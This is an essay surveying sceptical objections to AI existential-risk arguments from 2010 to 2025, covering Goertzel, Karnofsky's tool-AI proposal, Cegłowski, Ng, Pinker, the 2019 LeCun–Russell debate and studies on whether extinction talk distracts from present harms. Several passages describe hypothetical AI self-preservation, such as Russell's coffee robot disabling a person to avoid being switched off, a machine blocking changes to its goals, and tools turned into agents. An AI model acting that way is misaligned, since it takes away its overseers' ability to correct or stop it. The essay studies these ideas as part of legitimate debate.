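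That reply is correct, but it doesn't address Kruel's complaint that nobody had shown him where the 1% came from. A 1% chance of extinction would be an ordinary reason to spend money, since people insure their houses against smaller risks. The charge of Pascal's mugging applies only to someone who cannot defend the 1%, falls back on one in a billion, and says that the conclusion still holds.

### Goertzel's "Scary Idea"

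In October 2010 Ben Goertzel made a similar complaint about SIAI. He was an AI researcher who had held the title of director of research there, and SIAI had helped to fund OpenCog, his open-source project to build AGI. In *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, Goertzel (2010) wrote that he had at least skimmed everything Yudkowsky had published on the subject and had not found a clear logical argument. He promised to revise the post if someone sent him one.

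The "Scary Idea" was that anyone who built advanced AGI without a design proven safe in advance would very probably wipe out humanity. Goertzel agreed that this could happen, but he had to piece together the argument that it was probable himself. His reconstruction combined two ideas that Bostrom's book later relied on, an intelligence explosion and the complexity of human values, with the claim that a mind picked at random from all possible minds would probably not be friendly to humans. He found this last claim reasonably plausible but doubted the rest, for which he had seen no careful argument. In his view, SIAI had shown that something frightening was possible and then treated it as likely.

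Kruel pointed LessWrong to the post, as the thread *Ben Goertzel* (2010) acknowledges. Goertzel had presented the point about values as a worry that an AGI with roughly human values might soon lose all respect for them. One reader there objected that the main worry was that programmers underestimated how hard it would be to give a machine such values at all. The correction was fair, but it also supported Goertzel's complaint, because SIAI had no standard statement of its argument. Critics had to guess at the premises, and supporters could always answer that the critics had guessed wrong.

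Goertzel proposed getting the missing evidence by building early AGI systems, such as artificial toddlers and robot butlers, and studying how they thought and behaved. People could then form a theory and decide together whether to go further. He knew SIAI's supporters would object that if an early system could suddenly improve itself beyond anyone's control, the experiment itself would cause the catastrophe. Goertzel expected progress to be gradual enough for the experiments to be safe, but that was one of the points in dispute, so the two sides could agree on what evidence would help without agreeing that it was safe to collect.

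They also disagreed about which side had the burden of proof. Goertzel wrote his post after commenters had told him that his project might kill everyone, and one had compared working on AGI without complete certainty of its safety to committing the Holocaust. He answered, half joking, that people who held back beneficial AGI out of speculative fears were killing his grandmother, because AGI could cure diseases. Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype and a supporter of SIAI, argued the opposite side in a conversation with Karnofsky that GiveWell (2011) published. He said that if machines came to exceed people as far as people exceed insects, the world would surely change completely, so the burden fell on those who thought SIAI's work could not be useful.

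Tallinn had a good reason to study the problem, but it gave him no reason to think that SIAI in particular could solve it. Karnofsky argued this the following year.

### Karnofsky's critique and SIAI's partial agreement

Apart from an objection about tool AI, Karnofsky made two main arguments against SIAI's theory in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. The first was that SIAI's plan did not meet SIAI's own standard. He imagined that its researchers had designed a superintelligence with goals they believed to be safe, and that a hundred of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people had checked the proof. He still put the chance of disaster above 90% if they switched it on. He quoted a LessWrong member, Wei Dai, who had noted that cryptographers, even after decades of practice, often prove a system secure and later discover that the proof was wrong or used the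 wrong definition of security. Karnofsky described SIAI's plan as "the world's largest bet on a highly complex theory", and he thought complex plans usually fail without feedback.

Karnofsky also argued that SIAI's scenario needed many specific things to be true. AI might improve step by step, and the tools available along the way might change the world so much that any safety theory written in 2012 would be useless. He compared some of SIAI's work to designing Facebook before the internet was in use. He thought there was a more than 90% chance that SIAI's distinction between friendly and unfriendly goals would prove irrelevant or meaningless. This estimate was no better supported than the 1% offered to Kruel, and Karnofsky acknowledged that he did not have a tight argument for his views.

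Karnofsky then turned to evidence that SIAI could have produced without building anything. It had few impressive endorsements for an organisation making such important claims. Its staff seemed to believe they were unusually rational, but they had no commercial successes, major prizes or clear innovations. In 2009 SIAI had also lost almost $119,000 to theft, more than a fifth of that year's budget. Karnofsky said he could be persuaded by an official reply, of which he would read up to 50,000 words, or by better achievements or endorsements.

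Muehlhauser replied in July 2012 with *Reply to Holden on The Singularity Institute*. He agreed that SIAI's arguments were often vague, and quoted a writer who had tried to summarise Yudkowsky's side of the debate with Hanson and ended up with very little. He said the complaint about endorsements was generally true, and that to his knowledge SIAI had not tried very hard to get them. He conceded less on feedback, arguing that an organisation that makes forecasts about the next 30 years cannot quickly find out whether it was right, and that inventing commercial products would have distracted SIAI from its work.

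He also denied that the case depended on a sudden jump in ability. Muehlhauser outlined a shorter argument he had worked on with Christiano and two others: machines will eventually do most tasks, they will not necessarily do what people want, research can improve the odds, and it should start now. This was an early form of the gradual argument that supporters later developed. He wrote that they would love to turn it into a paper but had lacked the resources. It was close to the document Kruel had asked for two years earlier.

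Academic philosophers outside SIAI had begun to examine the argument. David Chalmers, a philosopher best known for his work on consciousness, wrote a paper on the intelligence explosion in 2010, and a journal invited others to respond. In *The Singularity*, he then replied to a symposium of 26 contributions. People with no stake in SIAI had now looked for flaws in the argument, though this did not settle whether it was right.

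### Cegłowski's talk of 2016

Six years after Goertzel's post, Maciej Cegłowski gave a talk in Zagreb that he later published on Idle Words. Bostrom's book had come out by then, so Cegłowski had a full statement of the case to attack, and he presented it fairly, as six premises. He thought the arguments were silly, but he also told his audience how to resist them if they seemed convincing.

Cegłowski asked his audience to imagine visitors in robes and beads who say that a UFO is coming in two years. Someone who takes the "inside view" examines what the visitors say and may be persuaded, while someone who takes the "outside view" notices that they live in a remote compound and speak in unison, and concludes that they belong to a cult. Cegłowski said he was extremely easy to persuade. He cited an essay by Scott Alexander, who when younger had believed one crackpot history after another until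 he noticed that they contradicted each other. Alexander decided that he could not trust his feeling of being convinced.

This objection is sensible for someone who cannot check a strange claim. Most people who announce the end of the world have been wrong, and a clever speaker can make a false claim sound true. MIRI, as SIAI was now called, accepted that an idea's strangeness is some evidence against it. But *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017) treated this only as a starting point, to be set aside once a person has heard the actual arguments. Many people had wrongly thought they could fly, but anyone who bet against the Wright brothers for that reason would have lost. The outside view counts equally against a true claim and a false one if both sound odd. MIRI added that missing the rare true claim matters little when people can test it easily, but could be fatal when they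 can't.

Cegłowski also complained that AI risk was "string theory for computer programmers", fun to think about but impossible to test with the technology of the time. He said that people who follow a long chain of abstract reasoning to a preposterous conclusion and still feel confident should not be running a culture. He thought believers multiplied enormous numbers by tiny probabilities until it seemed irrational to work on anything else. The group blog Boing Boing (2016) quoted that last passage when it recommended the talk in December.

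MIRI called the difficulty of testing such predictions "a huge problem", but answered that people rely more on theory as tests become more dangerous. Anyone can test a sandcastle design by building it, but a bad aeroplane may kill the test pilot, and existential risks are the most dangerous to test. MIRI also listed five beliefs and said that it would be much more sympathetic to Cegłowski if it stopped holding any one of them. One was that self-improving machines could double their abilities in closer to weeks than years. The list gave critics definite claims to attack, which SIAI had seldom offered in 2010.

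A LessWrong commenter was less polite about the talk and asked whether Cegłowski would have given it with Bostrom in the audience and ready to reply. The commenter also noticed that Cegłowski's own view, given near the end, was fairly agnostic. Cegłowski compared the study of the mind to alchemy in the seventeenth century, when careful experimenters asked good questions but lacked instruments precise enough to answer them. If people understand minds that badly, they have little basis for either predicting that AI will destroy humanity or ruling it out. Boing Boing's *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* (2026) still recommended the talk almost ten years later.

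### Which demands were fair

Kruel and Goertzel were right to ask for a written argument with its premises stated. SIAI could have written one without any new technology, and Muehlhauser more or less conceded the point. Carlsmith's 2021 paper provided most of what Kruel had wanted, including the probabilities, but critics kept asking for more. In 2023, for example, the economist Tyler Cowen called for a formal model. It was also fair to ask for outside criticism and a rough comparison with other risks, because donors have to choose between causes even when the numbers are poor.

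Karnofsky's questions about endorsements, achievements and stolen money were fair to ask about a charity, but they had little bearing on whether AI was dangerous, since a badly run charity can still be right about a risk.

In 2010, neither SIAI nor people who were sure that AI would be safe could have met a demand for accident statistics or an observed superintelligence. The lack of such evidence didn't count against the risk, because nobody would have had it yet whether or not such machines would turn out to be dangerous.

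Cegłowski himself gives the best example of an argument that served as evidence. He recounts on Idle Words that before the first atomic test in 1945, someone asked whether the explosion might set the atmosphere on fire by making nitrogen nuclei fuse. The physicists could not test this safely, so they calculated the answer and judged the margin of safety satisfactory. They could trust the calculation because they understood the laws of nuclear reactions fairly well. Nobody had comparable laws for how fast a machine could improve itself or what goals it would have, so the argument about AI was much weaker evidence. It justified studying the problem, but not near-certainty in either direction.

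Goertzel's demand to study early systems was the most useful one in the long run, because people could meet it gradually as AI improved. In 2010 they had little to study. A LessWrong member discussing his post pointed out how badly computers still played Go.

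## The objection that machines would not behave that way

Kruel and Goertzel had complained that nobody had shown the danger to be likely. Other sceptics went further and gave reasons to think machines would not behave as predicted. Many of them built software or robots for a living and reasoned from the systems they knew.

### Tool AI

In his 2012 critique of SIAI, Karnofsky argued that the organisation had overlooked a safer kind of AI. His example was Google Maps, which plans routes far better than he could. It scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic, shows the user the best one and stops. The user can follow the route, change the settings or ignore it. Karnofsky called such a program a tool and contrasted it with an agent, which acts on its own calculations. He thought a general AI could also work as a tool, and that it would be extremely useful and much less dangerous than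 an agent.

He had worked out the details a year earlier in emails to Jaan Tallinn, which GiveWell published as Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011). There he sketched the program in a few lines of pseudocode, an outline written for people rather than computers. In words, it does the following:

1. Turn the user's request into a rule for scoring outcomes.
2. Take the next action from a list of all possible actions.
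3. Predict from a fixed set of data what that action would lead to.
4. Score the outcome, and keep the action if it beats the best so far.
5. When the list is finished, report the best action.

An agent could run the first four steps unchanged and then carry out the winning action instead of reporting it. Karnofsky argued that the programmer chooses which last step to write. Nothing in the program favors a deceptive report either, because it scores the actions on its list and not its own report. He thought only the prediction in step 3 was beyond the people and computers of 2011. He expected programmers to manage it eventually by copying how humans make predictions and running that process on better hardware.

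Tallinn thought Karnofsky's step 3 hid all the potential problems. If someone asked the program a very hard mathematical question, it might need far more computing power to answer it, and Tallinn asked what would stop it from taking that power. Karnofsky replied that people predict the results of actions without performing them, and that he could not see how a computer working through a formula would interfere with the world.

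Tallinn also pointed out that a tool is easy to turn into an agent. Someone could write a trivial "master" program that keeps asking the tool for the best action and carries out every answer. He imagined one that asked what data to send over the internet to reduce the oxygen in the atmosphere. Rival teams would be tempted to write such programs, because a tool sits idle while it waits for a person. Developers later did connect LLMs to programs that act on their output. Karnofsky agreed that a powerful tool would be enormously dangerous, but mainly because of its owner, who could ask it for superweapons and take over the world without letting it act by itself. He doubted that anyone so reckless would bother with SIAI's theory of safe goals, so he thought security was the remedy.

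Finally, Tallinn argued that tool AI would make SIAI's work pointless only if three of Karnofsky's assumptions held. The first general AI had to be a tool, its calculations had to have no side effects, and nobody could use it to build an agent. Even if each assumption were independent and 90% likely, the chance of all three would be only 73%. Tallinn put it below 10%, and probably below 1%. Karnofsky thought the first assumption was overwhelmingly likely, since almost all software already worked as a tool. He concluded that they disagreed more about how people would use computers than about computers themselves.

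Yudkowsky answered on LessWrong later in 2012. He accepted that tool AI might be the right design, but thought the pseudocode left out most of the work. No program can go through all possible actions, because there are far too many. Even Google Maps does not check all possible routes. It took about 30 years of mathematics and programming to show that 20 moves are enough to solve a Rubik's Cube from any position, and people did it by inventing a new method and writing code to run it. A tool that planned better than people would also have to do original research and write programs, which would make it much less like Google Maps.

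Yudkowsky also worried about what the tool would report to its user. If a tool recommends a DNA sequence that will supposedly produce a cure for cancer, and nobody can follow the reasons, the user has to take the answer on trust. The programmer might then tell the tool to prefer plans that users will understand and believe, but the tool would then be scoring plans partly by how the user reacts to them. He borrowed an example from a LessWrong reader, in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The tool replies that the patient is certain to die soon, and the patient commits suicide in despair, which gets rid of the disease at no cost.

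Yudkowsky disagreed that software normally gives advice and waits. Cars adjust their fuel mixture and trading programs place orders without human approval, because getting it is often more trouble than it is worth. One reader of Karnofsky's post wrote that "any sufficiently advanced tool is indistinguishable from an agent". Another suspected that if this was true, the tool would have to be too advanced for anyone to build by accident.

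Yudkowsky's example shows that a report can do harm, but only if the program scores reports by their effect on the reader, which the program Karnofsky described did not do. Tallinn's point that a tool could be converted into an agent was harder to answer, because nothing in the design prevents it. Muehlhauser thought Karnofsky was wrong about tools but admitted that SIAI had never written clearly about the idea.

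### Centuries away

The roboticist Rodney Brooks told people to relax in an essay that Robohub republished as *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (2014). He thought nobody knew how to build a machine with intentions. He considered the Roomba, a robotic vacuum cleaner made by his former company, iRobot, perhaps the most purposeful robot in the world. It finds its way around rearranged furniture, avoids falling down stairs, and circles wherever it detects dirt rattling in its suction system, but it does not know that humans or houses exist. Brooks thought that with spectacular luck AI might have the intentions of a lizard within 30 years. He argued that to succeed in harming humanity, an AI would have to understand the world, outwit people and handle objects better than they do, which he expected to take centuries.

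Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, gave the best-known version of this argument in early 2015. He told Splinter, in *The case against killer robots*, that he did not work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. Either might become a serious problem in hundreds of years, he said, but he did not know how to work on it productively now. He pointed out that translation software had processed more parallel English and Chinese text than anyone could read in a lifetime and was still far worse than human translators. He took this as evidence that human-level AI would need very different methods.

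LessWrong readers discussed the remark in *Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI concerns* (UFAI means "unfriendly AI"). One objected that Ng had picked a problem that was obviously absurd to work on, without showing that AI risk was like it. Two supporters of safety research had already given a better reply in the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014). They expected human-level AI to arrive later than AI scientists generally did, but thought that making it safe would also take several decades. Safety work that takes 50 years can wait only ten years if AI is 60 years away, but 250 years if AI is 300 years away. Ng's comparison works only if he can be confident that the second case is closer to the truth.

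Brooks cited a study by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala of MIRI, which examined 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive and found no difference between those of experts and non-experts. Both groups tended to expect it 15 to 25 years after the prediction. Brooks concluded that everyone was guessing. This is a good reason to distrust people who say that AI is 20 years away, but it also counts against his own estimate of centuries.

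In 2016 Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, asked 193 fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence when superintelligence would arrive. Eighty answered. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, none expected it within 10 years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% more than 25 years, and 25% never. Etzioni treated anything more than 25 years away as "beyond the foreseeable horizon". According to the subtitle of his article in MIT Technology Review, few of the people who should know believed AI was a threat to humanity.

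Allan Dafoe, a political scientist at Yale, and Stuart Russell replied in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). They pointed out that Etzioni had not asked anyone about a threat. Russell had answered "more than 25 years" but was still worried. The same figures could have supported a headline that 75% of experts thought superintelligence was inevitable. An earlier survey that Bostrom used had asked about harm, and they reported that more than half of respondents saw at least a 15% chance of a bad or catastrophic outcome. But "bad" can mean much milder than extinction, so that survey did not measure existential risk very well either.

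Dafoe and Russell also warned against assuming that progress would be slow. On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, perhaps the leading nuclear physicist of the time, dismissed the idea of getting energy from atoms as "moonshine". Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction less than 24 hours later. This example shows that confident experts can be wrong, though not how often they are.

Etzioni apologised for quoting an insult to Bostrom but did not answer the complaint about his survey question. Dafoe and Russell were right about the survey, because a person can think a danger is both distant and serious. The survey still supported Ng and Brooks on the narrower point that few of the experts who answered expected superintelligence soon.

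### No drive to dominate

The psychologist Steven Pinker thought that people who feared AI misunderstood intelligence. In a passage quoted in *Fear our new robot overlords* (2016), he wrote that their scenarios "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence". In his view, intelligence is the ability to find new ways to reach a goal, but it does not supply the goal. He was still arguing later, in *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, that some humans want to dominate others because natural selection shaped their brains that way. In Popular Science's *We're told to fear robots* (2018), he also blamed the fear on a wider pessimism. He wrote that when pessimists have to admit that people are living longer and safer lives, they predict a catastrophe instead.

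Pinker's claim about goals is close to the orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom used to argue that AI was dangerous. The two drew different conclusions because Bostrom also relied on instrumental convergence, the idea that an AI would seek power only as a means to its other goals.

Pinker also replied that a system that made paperclips while ignoring everything else people wanted would be "artificially stupid", a remark reproduced in ArtsJournal's *Afraid The Robots Will Take Over?* This does not fit his own definition of intelligence, since a foolish goal does not make a machine stupid if goals are separate from intelligence. But he added that no technologically sophisticated society would build such a system and give it power. This claim about engineers became central to the argument a year later.

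LeCun and Zador's *Don't Fear the Terminator*, published in Scientific American on 26 September 2019, compared intelligence to horns or sharp claws, which help an animal survive but do not make it want to rule. Orangutans, for example, are highly intelligent and mostly live alone. Female Asian elephants cooperate closely without a clear hierarchy, while the males often fight for dominance to gain access to mates. LeCun and Zador attributed this behaviour more to testosterone than to intelligence. They argued that AI never had to evolve, so it would have no survival instinct unless someone gave it one. They considered weapons, lost jobs and unequal wealth more serious risks.

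### The Facebook thread of October 2019

LeCun shared the article on Facebook, where he was chief AI scientist. A commenter, Elliot Olds, objected that LeCun had never directly addressed instrumental convergence. Olds argued that an AI told to make as much money as possible on the stock market would resist being switched off, because it would make less money if it were off. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* records the exchange that followed.

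Russell replied with the example of a robot that fetches coffee. He described it as a Markov decision process, a mathematical model in which an agent chooses actions that lead, with certain probabilities, to new situations and rewards. The robot gets a reward only for fetching the coffee. A person might switch it off before it does, but the robot can press a button that disables the person.

Suppose the coffee is worth 1 and the chance of being switched off is *p*. If the robot leaves the person alone, its expected reward is 1 − *p*. If it presses the button, its expected reward is 1. So the best plan is to press the button whenever *p* is above zero, even if it is one in a million. The robot doesn't need hatred, love of power or a survival instinct to choose this plan.

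When Bengio asked him to respond, LeCun said that the robot would have no reason to protect itself once it had delivered the coffee. He said people would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a superintelligence an open-ended goal without safeguards, and that they could add new safeguards when something went wrong, as societies do with laws. If that failed, he argued, the machine would still be vulnerable to physical attack, much as a virus can kill a far more intelligent human. People could also build a second AI solely to stop the first, and LeCun thought the second would always win if it had similar computing power, because specialised machines beat general ones.

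Zador doubted that disabling people was the robot's best plan, since they might retaliate. He argued that a robot powerful enough to ignore retaliation could protect itself in other ways, such as by putting a force field around its off switch. Russell answered that disabling the person was the best plan in the model as he had defined it, and that a robot nobody could switch off was one of the things he wanted to avoid. Zador then compared the killer robot to 642 and −638 as a solution to X + Y = 4, which is correct but not natural or likely.

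LeCun compared Russell's example to warning that cars without brakes would kill people, and asked why anyone would leave out the brakes. In the model, a penalty *c* for pressing the button can serve as the brakes. The robot then gets 1 − *c* for pressing it and 1 − *p* for leaving the person alone. It will press only if *c* is smaller than *p*, so any penalty above 1 stops it from pressing.

Russell had shown that a harmless goal can make harmful behaviour worthwhile in the model, and LeCun had shown that one extra penalty can prevent it. But a penalty for pressing the button does not stop the robot from locking the door so that nobody can reach its off switch. Richard Mallah, another participant, objected that there were too many such exceptions to add one by one, and that companies had strong reasons to sell AI before getting it right.

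Francesca Rossi, an AI researcher, was more optimistic about teaching machines human values and asked why anyone would build a machine without them. Russell replied that people did it all the time, for example by building social media systems to get as many clicks as possible. LeCun said that Facebook had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier and had dropped time spent in the app as a criterion about two years before. Russell thought this proved his point, because Facebook had given the wrong goal to a system that reached billions of people and was fortunate to have been able to change it.

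These facts also supported LeCun, because Facebook had noticed the problem and changed the goal. He said he thought they agreed that nobody can predict all the effects of a fixed set of incentives, so people must be able to update a machine's objectives and must do so when something goes wrong. He suggested that they disagreed about the risk of accidentally building a machine powerful enough to threaten humanity, with bad objectives that nobody could change.

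This was a real disagreement, but much narrower than the one that started the thread. The question was now mainly whether people could still change a powerful machine after discovering a fault, rather than whether machines have a survival instinct. Instrumental convergence implies that the machine would have a reason to prevent the change, since a robot whose goal is to fetch coffee will probably fetch less of it if someone gives it a different goal. Bengio raised the possibility that a more intelligent AI could foil attempts to set its objectives. LeCun answered that people could build an equally powerful AI to set them, but Bengio pointed out that when one learning system judges another, the judge tends to be biased too.

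Alex Turner, an alignment researcher who writes as TurnTrout, was less impressed by the thread and doubted that anyone had significantly changed their mind. He often agreed with Russell and Bengio, but thought everyone should have asked how likely it is that seeking power is the best plan, given the environment and the goals a machine might have. His criticism applies to both sides, since neither a single example of a coffee robot nor the claim that dangerous plans are unnatural shows how common such plans are.

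### Limits on intelligence

François Chollet, a Google engineer who created the AI programming library Keras, argued in 2017 that an intelligence explosion was impossible. In a summary that Crivello quotes in *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, Chollet described the brain as one part of a larger system that includes a body, an environment, other people and a culture. He argued that most human intelligence is stored outside the brain, in civilisation, and that people's surroundings limit what they can do more than their brains do, so a better brain alone would achieve little. Mind Matters (2018) reported that he expected intelligence to keep growing, but at a linear pace like other scientific progress.

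Chollet had complained that believers treated intelligence as a superpower with almost supernatural effects. In MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), Yudkowsky replied that this was a good description of humans as chimpanzees see them. He added that the technology of 2017 would have looked like magic in 1517.

The second comparison supports Chollet at least as much as Yudkowsky. Human brains hardly changed in those five centuries, so most of the difference came from accumulated knowledge. The chimpanzee comparison is better evidence for Yudkowsky, because chimpanzees can live beside a human city without learning to build one. Brains and accumulated knowledge both matter, and an AI that can read what people have written starts with much of that knowledge.

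Yudkowsky also noted that Go programs had recently improved very fast without rewriting themselves, so AI could advance quickly even if Chollet was right about self-improvement. By then some supporters of the case had stopped relying on an intelligence explosion, and Chollet's argument did little to weaken their version.

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist who took the sceptical side with LeCun at the 2023 Munk Debate, questioned a different premise in a New York Times op-ed in October 2019. She argued that intelligence cannot simply be detached from goals, values and common sense. If so, a superintelligent machine is unlikely to misunderstand a request so badly that it destroys the people who made it.

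Mitchell expected machines to be safe because intelligence brings sensible goals with it, which is almost the opposite of the view held by Pinker, LeCun and Zador, who expected them to be safe because it brings none. The usual reply to her is that an AI could understand what people want without pursuing it. Her argument is stronger against stories in which an AI takes an order too literally than against those in which it understands the order and pursues something else.

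### Where the sides parted

Russell's model showed that, in principle, a machine could seek power without anyone building in a desire for it. It did not show how often real machines would do so. Russell argued that people did not need to know how a future system would work to see the danger in making it better at pursuing a fixed goal. LeCun replied that almost no AI system in 2019 pursued a goal while in use. Developers trained systems beforehand, he said, and the systems then carried out their tasks without regard to the training objective.

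LeCun and Bengio also disagreed about whether people would fix faults in time. LeCun thought AI would follow the pattern of early jetliners, which lost wings, and early cars, which had no seat belts. Engineers learned from those accidents because most people survived them. Bengio worried that as machines grew more powerful, mistakes would do more harm and leave less time to react.

The last disagreement was about when to start thinking about dangerous machines. LeCun said the debaters were "arguing about the sex of angels" because no one had even the beginnings of a design for autonomous, intelligent machines. In 2020 Etzioni suggested some warning signs, including fully self-driving cars and AI doctors. One reader replied that developers would have to solve some safety problems before anyone could use such systems, but that those solutions might not work for more general AI. Bengio did not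 expect dangerous machines soon either, but he thought it was not too early to think about them.

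## The objection that talk of extinction distracts from present harms

Ng, Brooks and LeCun thought worrying about extinction was a waste of effort. Other critics argued that the worry did damage. They said AI was already causing harm through biased decisions, surveillance, lost jobs and the growing power of a few companies, and that warnings of a future catastrophe used up the public's limited attention and legislators' limited time.

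*The AI we should fear is already here* (2021), by the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu, made this case in the Washington Post. He thought AI was nowhere near general intelligence, but that people were already using it harmfully. Employers used it to monitor warehouse staff, and American courts relied on it in bail and sentencing decisions. He and three colleagues had found that firms which increased their use of AI by 1% cut their hiring by about 1%. Acemoglu considered mediocre AI especially bad for workers, because it replaced them without raising productivity enough to create other jobs. He urged readers to recognise these costs "and stop worrying about evil super-intelligence".

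Acemoglu did not explain why people couldn't worry about both present and future harms. In *Contra Acemoglu On...Oh God, We're Doing This Again, Aren't We?*, published on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander called it nonsensical to claim that because AI causes problems now, it can't cause problems later. Acemoglu conceded in a longer paper, *Harms of AI* (2021), that there was no conclusive evidence that the costs he described were imminent or substantial, so some of his present harms were partly predictions too.

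Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) made the objection more forcefully on 31 March, in reply to the open letter calling for a pause in AI training. The letter had cited their paper on stochastic parrots. They listed harms that it left out: companies exploited workers and took data on a massive scale, synthetic media spread prejudice and made information less reliable, and power was becoming concentrated in a few hands. They agreed with some of the letter's proposals, such as watermarks, but thought these were "overshadowed by fearmongering and AI hype", according to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*. They argued that talk of powerful digital minds distracts people by leading them to treat the machine as the one acting, when the responsibility lies with the companies that build it. Margaret Mitchell, a co-author, told Reuters, in *AI experts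 disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, that "ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have".

In June 2023 the scientific journal Nature published an editorial headed "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The philosophers Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues find two complaints in it in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025). One was that doomsday talk encouraged nations to race each other to develop AI, which brought technology companies investment and weakened calls to regulate them. The other was that it let a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion. That October Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to campaign against biased AI, said that ranking hypothetical dangers above existing harms shifted money and legislators' attention away from those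 harms.

### Three claims in one

These critics often treated three separate claims as one: that extinction is unlikely, that present harms matter more, and that talk of extinction reduces action on present harms. A person can accept any one of them without the others. For example, someone might believe that extinction is a real danger and that headlines about it were pushing a privacy bill off the agenda, while a person who found the danger absurd might see no sign that the headlines had affected the bill.

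Whether present harms matter more than extinction depends partly on how likely extinction is, which nobody can directly test. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), a reply to the one-sentence statement of May 2023, argued that a global priority should be urgent as well as important, and pointed to the pandemic, the war in Ukraine and climate change. It added that if the signatories thought existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the industry leaders among them should shut down their data centres at once. This was a fair challenge to the executives who signed, but many signatories did not run data centres.

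The philosopher Huw Price, in *Big bang, low bar* (2024), accused Nature's editors of ignoring the basic safety rule that the worse an outcome would be, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can dismiss it. He suggested commercial aviation's accident rate, about one serious accident in ten million flights, as a crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from AI that could wipe out humanity. He thought the editors could not possibly have had the expertise to show that the risk was that low.

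Price's rule explains why somebody should study an unlikely catastrophe, but not how to rank it against other harms. A one-in-ten-million chance of killing all eight billion people amounts to 800 expected deaths, while a 1% chance amounts to 80 million. A harm that already affects millions of people could easily outrank the first risk, but less easily the second. The rule also doesn't address whether warnings about extinction take attention away from other issues, a causal claim that researchers have begun to test.

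### What the headlines did to readers

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, by the political scientists Hoes and Gilardi (2025), reports three online experiments run between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third had 4,800 Americans. Some participants read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI as an existential risk. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times to keep the writing style the same across topics.

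Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years and how large their impact would be. The table shows how ratings from people who read the existential headlines differed from the control group's. The figures in brackets are p-values, adjusted for the number of tests. A p-value is the chance of a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect. Researchers usually want a value below 0.05.

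| Rating | First study | Second study | Third study |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 (below 0.01) | not measured | +0.25 (0.01) |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 (below 0.01) | not measured | +0.12 (0.22) |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | not measured | +0.36 (0.37) | +0.07 (0.71) |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | not measured | −0.42 (0.051) | +0.11 (0.67) |

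The existential headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, but they did not consistently lower concern about immediate harms. Only the drop of 0.42 points in the second study supports the critics, and it narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance and did not recur in the larger third study. People in the third study also rated AI as more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so, whichever headlines they had read.

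*More evidence x-risk amplifies action against current AI* describes a smaller survey with a similar result. Among its 82 respondents, those who answered questions about AI safety first were somewhat more supportive of policies against AI bias. The sample is small, so this is only weak evidence.

A LessWrong post, *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, concluded from Hoes and Gilardi's paper that the claim of distraction "simply is not true". This goes too far, because the participants saw a few headlines once and rated each kind of harm separately, so they could worry about all of them. An editor with one front page, or a legislator with time for one bill, has to choose between them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, also treats the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves open what happens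 to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

### Laws, searches and grants

In December 2023 a member of the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for people seeking the most effective ways to do good, looked at laws, funding and public interest for signs that talk of extinction was distracting from present harms. The writer worked in AI governance and was closer to those worried about extinction than to their critics, but complained that people on both sides asserted an answer without checking.

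The evidence from legislation mostly contradicted the critics. President Biden's executive order on AI, announced in October 2023, covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs. Members of Congress introduced bills that year on deepfakes, workers' rights and liability for content. At the British summit at Bletchley Park, however, three of the four sessions on risks dealt with subjects related to existential risk. The author counted this as weaker evidence that existential risk was crowding out present harms, because an international summit has good reason to focus on global dangers.

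The author also compared Google searches about existential risk from AI with searches for 14 other topics, using a model that allowed for general interest in AI. For ten topics, the estimated effect was indistinguishable from zero. Interest in existential risk seemed to slightly raise interest in Bender and in the Algorithmic Justice League, and to slightly lower it in copyright and in "AI ethics". A rise of one standard deviation (a typical-sized swing) in searches about existential risk went with a fall of 0.3 standard deviations for copyright and 0.1 for AI ethics. The author named only copyright as a possible exception to the pattern that interest in existential risk did not reduce interest in present harms.

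Funders continued to support organisations working on present harms. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years. In August 2023 it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, almost four times as much per year. Ford's support for Gebru's Distributed AI Research Institute went from $1 million over three years to $1.1 million over two. In November 2023, ten American philanthropies announced plans to spend more than $200 million on present harms.

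These figures make a collapse in support very unlikely, but they cannot rule out a smaller loss. Interest in all AI topics grew after ChatGPT, and nobody can observe how much money and attention present harms would have received without the talk of extinction. Foundations can take months to approve a grant, so some may have decided on their grants before the warnings of spring 2023. The author admitted that the search model probably missed other influences.

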